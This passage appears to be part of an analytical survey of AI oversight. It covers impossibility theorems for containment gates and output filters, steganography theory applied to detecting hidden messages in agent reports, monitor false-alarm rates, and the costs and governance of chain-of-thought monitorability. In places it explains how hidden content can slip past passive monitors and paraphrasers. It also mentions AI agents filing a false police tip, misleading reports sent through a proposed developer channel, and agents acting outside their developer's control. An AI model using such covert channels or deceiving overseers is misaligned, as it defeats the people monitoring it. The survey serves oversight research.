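A gate can run only the programs it can verify and refuse the rest, as a gate for proof-carrying code does, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. The halting problem doesn't rule out such a gate, but it does guarantee that the gate will refuse some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment doesn't allow those refusals.

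*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines this trade-off for filters that read a model's output. A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model could produce any finite string of text, an exact filter exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

Anyone with an exact filter could find out whether a string is forbidden by searching for a prompt that can produce it and then checking the filter's verdict, so the filter would provide an algorithm for deciding the policy. If no such algorithm exists, every filter must make infinitely many mistakes, because engineers could correct a finite number by listing the exceptions. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must then also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

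Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error, so a filter could be wrong about infinitely many strings and still rarely make mistakes in practice, if no model ever writes them. If outputs have a maximum length, an exact filter exists in principle, because a finite list could give the correct label for every possible output. That list would be too long to use. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the number of possible 10,000-token outputs has about 53,000 digits.

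Refusing too much can also be dangerous. Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked output might have contained a warning, a remedy or evidence that the policy itself was wrong.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gate that accepts only evidence a machine can check in finite time. The rule determines what such evidence can establish.

| Rule for a program | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
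|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

An observer can see a forbidden action when it happens, but a program that hasn't taken one yet may still do so later. Secrecy, here a version of noninterference, is harder to check because it requires comparing runs with different secrets. If one run publishes a line and the other has published nothing so far, the second may have finished or may just be slow, so an observer may never be certain of a leak.

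Pérez-Acle describes a program that nobody knows how to classify as safe or unsafe. It searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Tests of up to a million steps found no violation, but they can't rule out a later one. A gate that refuses what it can't verify would reject this program, which would not hurt a company that only wants a rounding error fixed.

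Longer rulebooks don't solve the general problem. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. A time limit makes every question decidable, because the gate can run the program in isolation until the limit. But a checker that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs. If programs may run for an hour, checking one can delay its start by almost an hour.

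Pérez-Acle therefore recommends giving the gate an easier task. The company could require the gate to accept every repair that follows an approved template and refuse any that contacts an outside server. The gate could either accept or refuse any other repair. It then needs only a checkable list that includes every repair it must accept and none that it must refuse.

If the gate can intercept actions, it may not need to predict them. It can let the Goldbach program run and stop it just before the forbidden action. Amer and colleagues prove that a component that sees every action and can stop each one can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. Such a gate can prevent a model from deleting a database or contacting a server, provided that no action bypasses it. Interception is much less useful for text, because sending a paragraph is the same action whether it informs or misleads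 the engineer who reads it.

### Detecting hidden content

The theory of hidden messages starts from a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1983. In the version retold in *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), two prisoners want to plan an escape, but every message between them passes through a warden. If the warden notices anything secret, both prisoners go into solitary confinement, so they have to hide their plan in messages that look innocent.

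Simmons was thinking of a real problem in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to check compliance with treaties. A sensor might report the number of missiles, but it must not reveal their locations. Each country needed to know whether the other's equipment could secretly encode the locations in permitted reports. A company has a similar problem when it lets a coding agent report on its repairs but not on customers' data.

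Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test, following a version first presented in 1998. Let C(m) be the probability of message m when the sender writes normally, and S(m) its probability when the sender hides something. The relative entropy between the two is

D = Σ C(m) · log₂(C(m) / S(m))

where Σ means adding up over all possible messages. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they move apart.

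D limits how well any warden can do. If the warden wrongly accuses a share α of innocent senders and catches a share p of guilty ones, then

α · log₂(α / p) + (1 − α) · log₂((1 − α) / (1 − p)) ≤ D

Suppose the coding agent normally writes "fixed" in half of its reports and "corrected" in the other half. When it hides something, it writes "fixed" 75% of the time. For one report,

D = 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.25) ≈ 0.21 bits

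If the reports are independent, their relative entropies add, giving a total of about 21 bits for 100 reports. The table shows the limit for a warden who reads 100 reports and may accuse at most 5% of innocent senders.

| Share of "fixed" when the agent hides something | D per report | Most guilty senders a warden could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.21 bits | More than 99.99% |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | About 90% |
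| 51% | 0.0003 bits | About 11% |
| 50% | 0 | 5% |

These are upper limits, and an actual test may do worse. The chance of missing a guilty sender falls exponentially with the number of reports, at a rate set by D. But if the frequency of an agent's habit changes only from 50% to 51%, the warden needs about 700 times as many reports as for a change from 50% to 75%.

The last row is the most important for AI safety. If messages with hidden content have exactly the same probabilities as ordinary ones, the warden can't tell them apart by reading them. A warden who catches 80% of guilty senders will also accuse 80% of innocent ones. Cachin proves that this can happen when ordinary messages leave the sender enough freedom and the sender and receiver share a secret. The limit holds no matter how intelligent the warden is or how much computing power it has.

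Processing a message can't increase D, so a monitor that reads only a summary of an agent's reports can't have a higher limit than one that reads the originals.

Cachin warns that these results are only as good as the description of ordinary messages. A language model's ordinary messages are hard to describe, because its choice of words varies with the task and changes with training. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* argues that the classical tests can't be applied to reasoning text without a reference for what is ordinary. If a model has been hiding content in its messages from the start, developers may have no clean messages to compare them with.

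The paper proposes examining how a message changes its receiver's behaviour instead of how unusual the message looks. This could expose hidden content even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text, but only if the content has a measurable effect.

### A warden who rewrites

Cachin's limits apply to a passive warden, who reads messages but doesn't change them. An active warden alters each message before passing it on. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased, which showed that the choice of word had mattered. The censor couldn't have known that from the telegram alone.

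A paraphraser is an active warden in this sense. It rewords every message, so it can destroy hidden content that no statistical test could find.

A sender can hide information in how it chooses to express a message. Anderson and Petitcolas argue that the warden can randomize all of these choices if it understands the messages as well as the sender and receiver do, and if the choices can be separated cleanly from the meaning. Otherwise the warden can only reduce how much hidden information gets through. This is why paraphrasing is better at removing information hidden in wording than information hidden in the choice of ideas.

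Anderson and Petitcolas also give an upper limit on how much hidden content a message can carry. The limit is the difference between the space needed to record the message exactly and the space needed to record only its meaning. If the exact wording of the agent's report takes 100 bits and its meaning takes 60, at most 40 bits are available for hidden content. But they caution that this figure doesn't establish how much a sender could hide safely.

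The warden's changes also have a limit. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* mathematically models an active warden as someone who may corrupt each message but must keep it close to the original. A warden who replaced every report with a random one would stop all hidden messages, but the engineer would no longer learn whether the error was fixed.

### Filtering a model with something cheaper

A filter that costs as much to run as the model it checks would double the cost of every answer, which is one reason to want a weaker filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives another. If developers had a filter as capable as the model, they could use it in place of the model if they trusted it, and would have to find a way to check it too if they didn't.

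Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. It assumes that innocent prompts vary widely and that the filter must accept nearly all of them. While developers train the filter, it can try prompts on the model, but it can't read the model's weights when in use. The theorem also relies on the cryptographic assumption that certain problems take a minimum amount of time to solve. Cryptographers widely believe assumptions of this kind but have not proved them.

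Under these assumptions, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues prove this by contradiction too. They describe a model for which telling the prompts apart would require solving one of these problems. A fast filter that succeeded would have solved the problem in less than the minimum time.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers. For any model, there is a second model with about the same running time, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result is relevant only when harm is hard to judge from the answer. They give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly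 recommending that a company drop certain kinds of client.

Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that intelligence can't be separated from judgement, so developers can't make a powerful model they don't trust safe by attaching an outside filter. They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard more capable agents with an AI that has no goals and only explains the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guard would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then still need the untrusted system.

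One answer to these limits is that checking something can be far easier than producing it, as with formal proofs. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that accepts only programs with proofs, because it also rejects harmless programs that lack one. The theorem about prompts also doesn't cover a form with a few permitted entries, since innocent entries on a short form hardly vary.

The theorem also doesn't cover monitors that read activations. The filters it rules out have no access to the model's internals, whereas a probe reuses the model's own calculations with little extra compute. This gives developers a reason to try probes, though it doesn't prove that probes will catch what text filters miss.

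Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses that looked artificial have caused real damage before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a type of program flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it isn't evidence that any existing model behaves like the ones in the proofs.

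### The claim that monitoring is impossible

*On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) argues much more broadly that nobody can accurately monitor advanced AI systems. But the paper uses "monitor" to mean predicting a system's capabilities before they appear. For any input, the monitor would have to name the correct subset of a list of possible capabilities, and a list of only ten has 1,024 subsets.

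The paper supports the claim with several practical difficulties. People react more slowly than AI systems, complex systems behave in ways nobody expected from their parts, and people can't follow everything that happens inside a large network. These difficulties are real. For example, OpenAI's tests in March 2026 gave little warning of how well GPT-6 Astra would be able to control its chain of thought six months later. But the difficulties don't prove the claim. The paper itself sometimes says only that monitoring is "likely to be impossible", and it allows that people may be able to predict some specific capabilities.

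A gate also doesn't have to predict a model's capabilities. It can block every request to an outside server, whether or not anyone knew the model could break into one. Yampolskiy's argument therefore applies more directly to decisions about whether to train or release a model than to monitoring its messages.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) claims that "monitoring faces fundamental limits". It cites both Alfonseca and colleagues and Ball and colleagues. It also points out that checking simple properties is NP-complete even for some finite neural networks, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

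Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is about predicting whether a whole program will ever do harm. Großmann describes their theorem as being about deciding, while a system runs, whether an action will cause harm. If the harm is a known action, a gate can block it when the program is about to perform it, without predicting anything in advance. Großmann's description fits better when an action looks harmless and its damage comes later, such as sending an email that persuades someone to release a faulty program.

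Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that developers can solve narrower problems, but argues that general guarantees must also hold in the worst case. Großmann also considers *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* as a counterargument, but replies that its guarantees depend on an accurate world model, which is hard to build for an open and changing environment.

Another counterargument is that a filter may be good enough without being perfect. Großmann answers that rare failures add up, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. Failures can also spread if the system copies itself or influences others. This argument is strong where a single failure can't be undone, such as the theft of a copy of the weights, but weaker where the company can undo the damage. It is therefore a better argument for setting different standards for different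 channels than for giving up on monitors.

### From the worst case to actual models

A worst-case theorem proves that a difficult case exists, but not that anyone will encounter it. Pérez-Acle looked for difficult cases by simulating 2.2 million random programs, and found that these seldom made it hard to certify safe programs, while programs designed to contradict the gate did. The one kind of error that longer testing never removed came from the secrecy rule, when a program might publish more later.

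Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that they haven't met one of the bad cases. The researchers doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligent system.

A misaligned model may choose its messages with the gate in mind, so an average over random programs is too optimistic. But the model is also unlikely to match the opponent in a proof, because it has limited computing power, knows only some things about the gate and still has to finish its task. The theorems don't establish whether such a model could find the difficult cases or would try to.

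Cachin's theorem doesn't determine how much of a model's freedom to choose its wording is actually used to pass information. Two copies of a model may have thousands of equivalent wordings to choose from but no shared secret or habit that gives those choices a meaning. Subliminal learning suggests that a shared base model can sometimes replace an agreement, but nobody can calculate from the theorem how much information passes this way, so developers have to measure it for each pair of models.

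Amer and colleagues recommend writing measurable rules for filters. If what counts as harmful depends on a text's meaning or effect, inspecting the text can't exactly enforce a rule that a system must never produce harmful text. They would instead set a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. A company could then test whether its filter passes at most one harmful command in 10,000 when a particular model does ordinary repairs, and test separately how the rate changes when the same model is told to get a harmful command through.

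## The costs of restriction and the rules proposed for it

An error rate that looks small in a test can still produce more alarms than a company's staff can read, because almost everything an agent sends is harmless. Restriction also uses computing power and slows agents down, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid it. Several organisations have proposed rules or norms to counter that pressure.

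### False alarms

Suppose a company's agents send 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor catches 99% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Messages | Number per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 9,999.9 |

Staff receive about 10,000 alarms, and only about 10 of them are real. Checking them all at five minutes each takes more than 800 hours, so the company would need over 100 people working eight-hour days. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one.

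A monitor that caught every dangerous message would hardly change this, since it would add only one real alarm every ten days. The company needs a lower rate of false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one harmless message in 100,000, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

A second stage of review can achieve much of this. If a slower, more careful monitor reads only the flagged messages and passes on 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, people have to check about 109 alarms a day, which takes nine hours. About nine of those alarms are real. Because the second monitor reads only 1% of the traffic, it raises the total cost of monitoring by only about half, even if it costs 50 times as much per message as the first.

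However, the second monitor checks only the messages that the first one flagged, so it can't catch the dangerous ones that the first missed, and it wrongly clears a few more. Together the two catch 94% of dangerous messages, compared with 99% for the first alone. The calculation also assumes that the monitors make unrelated mistakes. The second monitor will probably misjudge more than 1% of the harmless messages it receives, because these are the ones that the first wrongly flagged. If it misjudges 20%, people get about 2,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 200 is real. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to share mistakes.

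A monitor that is accurate enough for reviewing logs afterwards may be useless as a gate that holds each flagged message until a person has checked it, because false alarms are more disruptive there. If a task takes 500 messages and the gate wrongly stops 1% of them, the chance of finishing without an interruption is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The chance rises to 95% if a message is held only when a second monitor with the same error rate also flags it, provided the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated.

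### The price of readable reasoning

Developers can also use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. In OpenAI's monitorability tests, Guan and colleagues found that such a model can often match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power in total.

Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. Suppose a model with 400 billion weights solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion weights needs 12,000. The larger model uses about 1.6 quadrillion operations and the smaller one 2.4 quadrillion, or 50% more. A company might readily accept the extra computation for an agent that can change its live shop, but a provider with millions of users would notice it on every answer. Substituting a smaller model is also impossible for tasks that only the largest model can do.

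Keeping messages between agents in words has a price too, since teams that exchanged activations ran about four times as fast in some tests.

Making a model more monitorable may cost less than these figures suggest. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage at the end of training, with a reward for informative reasoning much like the one Anwar and colleagues tested. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable: one after its reasoning text was compressed, one after training against a monitor, and one after training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three, though these were test cases that researchers had deliberately altered. Developers would pay for this stage once per model, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

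### Why competition pushes the other way

Even a modest cost matters if a rival avoids it. Suppose two developers each earn 10 units of profit with readable models. If only one switches to a cheaper, less readable design, it takes 3 units from the other. Any developer that switches also accepts a risk of undetected incidents, which it counts as a loss of 2 units.

| One developer's choice | Its result if the rival stays readable | Its result if the rival switches |
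|---|---|---|
| Stay readable | 10 | 7 |
| Switch | 11 | 8 |

Each developer does better by switching, whatever the other does, but if both switch, they end up with 8 instead of 10. Some of the harm from an incident also falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, so a developer may give the risk too little weight.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, think that most leading developers are in roughly this position. They appear to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that its competitors will too. Public reporting could provide that assurance and also make it embarrassing to let monitorability decline. In the example, a loss of reputation worth more than 1 unit would make staying readable the better choice in both columns.

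OpenAI reported a drop in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. The report drew wide criticism and questions from a US senator, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a developer's reputation may not be enough. They also report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about monitoring its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning was still legible and informative.

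Better text prediction by itself seems to reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning, so some of the loss may occur without a choice between two designs. draganover asks all leading developers to publish how prediction ability and this need are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

### A direct line to the developer

Restriction can also block messages that developers would want to receive. *AI Assistants Should Have a Direct Line to Their Developers* (Kulveit, 2024) proposes a channel for such messages. An AI assistant has to follow its developer's principles while working for users, but it cannot ask the developer what those principles mean in a new situation. Kulveit compares the assistant to a customer service representative whose manager watches through one-way glass and never speaks to them.

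Suppose the shop's owner asks the coding agent to record every customer's movements on the site, and the agent has been trained both to follow the owner's instructions and to protect customers' privacy. At present, the agent has to guess which should come first. Under Kulveit's proposal, it could put a note between special markers, and software would send the note to the model's developer without showing it to the user. Such notes could report a conflict between principles, an unfamiliar situation, a pattern that might indicate a new risk, or a task beyond the model's abilities.

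Kulveit suggests starting with one-way reports, which avoid many of the risks of a conversation. Stronger models might later answer some of the questions. Kulveit wrote the essay with help from Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which suggested its comparison with customer service.

A commenter liked the idea but doubted that it would survive commercially, because customers might choose a different assistant if theirs could report on them, just as a business would share less with a consultant who recorded their meetings. Kulveit's essay argues that the privacy problem is manageable because developers already need to monitor their models in use, and because reports could describe general patterns and leave out personal details unless safety required them. This may not reassure a company that discusses trade secrets with its assistant.

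The proposed direct line would also give a misaligned model a new channel to the people who can change or release the model, and the user could not see what passed through it. The model might send misleading reports. Developers could reduce this risk by using a form with a few fixed entries, but then the model could not explain a problem nobody had foreseen. The model might also send no reports, so developers could not treat silence as evidence that nothing was wrong.

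Reports also take up the developer's attention. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and the model files a report in one of every 10,000, the developer receives 10,000 reports a day, about the same as the number of alarms in the earlier example.

Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments, which is some reason to think models would use such a line. A place to report impossible tasks might also have helped in the Hugging Face incident, although nobody has tested whether those agents would have used it.

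### What developers have recommended and promised

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that leading developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum turned this into four industry norms in January 2026, in a brief also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*:

- Develop standard tests of monitorability, then run them and report the results.
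- All else equal, avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning, until tools for reading activations are equally informative.
- Use monitorability scores in decisions about algorithms, data and architecture.

Under the last norm, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. According to the brief, other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, rewarding good reasoning steps might improve safety even if it made the chain of thought harder to monitor.

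These qualifications make the norms easy to satisfy. All else is rarely equal, because a developer considers a less readable architecture only if it has some other advantage. About seven months after the brief appeared, OpenAI, a founding member of the Forum, released Astra, which uses a limited form of recurrent depth. The brief's norms also don't mention messages between agents.

Individual companies have made more specific commitments. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought and a requirement to monitor them when it trains or tests highly capable models with tools. OpenAI could change these policies, but abandoning them would be awkward because it describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of its safety cases. Its chief scientist also told reporters that OpenAI was discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations, according to Axios.

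Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, compares how much of a model's reasoning three companies let customers see. Anthropic can return the raw chain of thought, a summary or only a signature. OpenAI returns summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in its own console but sends customers' programs only a signed code. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't recommend publishing raw reasoning, because public scrutiny would give developers a reason to clean it up. Davies and Bearman add that rivals could train their own models on raw reasoning and that it sometimes contains dangerous information.

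They therefore propose giving access to qualified outsiders and publishing five indicators, which they selected from 21 candidates.

| What monitoring depends on | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model has to write out complex reasoning | Whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture |
| People can read the text | A legibility score on a standard scale |
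| The text matches the computation | Scores on a range of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviours it misses |
| Reading the text adds something | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone |

Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. None of the three had reported all five indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one developer, so a full report seems feasible. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests to developers, partly to make the indicators harder to game. One drawback, which they acknowledge in current reports, is that results from different tests are hard to compare.

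Chief executives of leading AI companies have recently committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI. The paper recommends that the evaluators examine how developers monitor and secure the agents they use internally, as well as whether the models are aligned. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

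monika_j and Hobbhahn propose specific claims for such evaluators to test. These include whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, whether they would detect an agent that had begun operating outside its developer's control, and whether the monitors themselves deserve trust. Apollo Research, the organisation Hobbhahn leads, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Evaluators of this kind could measure the false-alarm rates and staff workloads that determine whether anyone acts on an alarm.

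### What governments and lawyers have proposed

As of December 2026, no binding rule requires developers to keep their models' reasoning readable or make agents communicate in plain language. Davies and Bearman say that even reporting monitorability is voluntary.

The UK has chosen guidance for now. On 22 September, the prime minister committed the government to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed on 12 October. It argues that AI progress has outpaced several of developers' oversight practices and that risks now arise earlier, during development. AISI invites developers to help develop better practices, which could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

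Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, published a blueprint for a federal law in August (ARI, 2026). The law would set minimum safety standards for a handful of well-resourced developers, and the government would independently check that they meet them. The government would also regularly receive confidential information about the models developers use internally and about the automation of AI research. This information would be much less useful if officials could see what an agent did but not why.

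The same concern arises in court. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that greater capability must not come with less scrutiny. They start from the incidents of 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

Readable records of the coding agent's reasoning matter legally. Suppose the agent sends customers' data to an outside server, and the customers sue. Without a readable record, a court has only the transfer as evidence. If a record shows that the agent misread an address, the case may depend on whether the company tested it properly. If the record shows that the agent knew the transfer was forbidden, and the company had seen similar reasoning before, the company looks much more careless.

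If a model's reasoning were unreadable, a company could still be held accountable under some laws, which make it responsible for harm whether or not it was careless. Unreadable reasoning is a bigger problem for laws that depend on what the company knew or should have known. A readable record can also mislead a court if it doesn't faithfully reflect the model's reasoning.

### The case against binding rules

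RAND, a policy research organisation, warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness. It was discussing rules to protect AI systems, but a duty to keep reasoning readable could have similar effects. RAND also notes that competitive pressure casts doubt on self-regulation. ARI's blueprint would address the concern about small firms by covering only a few large developers. A duty to report would also be less burdensome than a duty to keep reasoning readable because, as Davies and Bearman point out, it regulates what developers report, not what they build.

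A law that set a minimum legibility score to protect the chain of thought might also make it less faithful. The easiest way to comply could be to train the chain of thought to read well, which the Frontier Model Forum advises against.

Writing rules too early is also a risk. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. A law that required monitors to read chains of thought could oblige developers to keep paying for those monitors after a better method appears.

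Others think the recent emphasis on locking agents down is misplaced. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. That gap would be a reason to spend more on monitoring, and it would make the loss of readable reasoning more serious.

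How much a monitorability rule would restrict AI development depends on why models are becoming harder to read. If the main cause is a design choice such as recurrent depth, a rule could forbid that choice with a limited loss of performance. If OpenAI is right that the main cause is greater intelligence, a rule that set a minimum level of monitorability would eventually limit how capable models could become. Supporters of slower AI development might welcome that limit, but it would demand much more of developers than keeping their models' reasoning in plain English.
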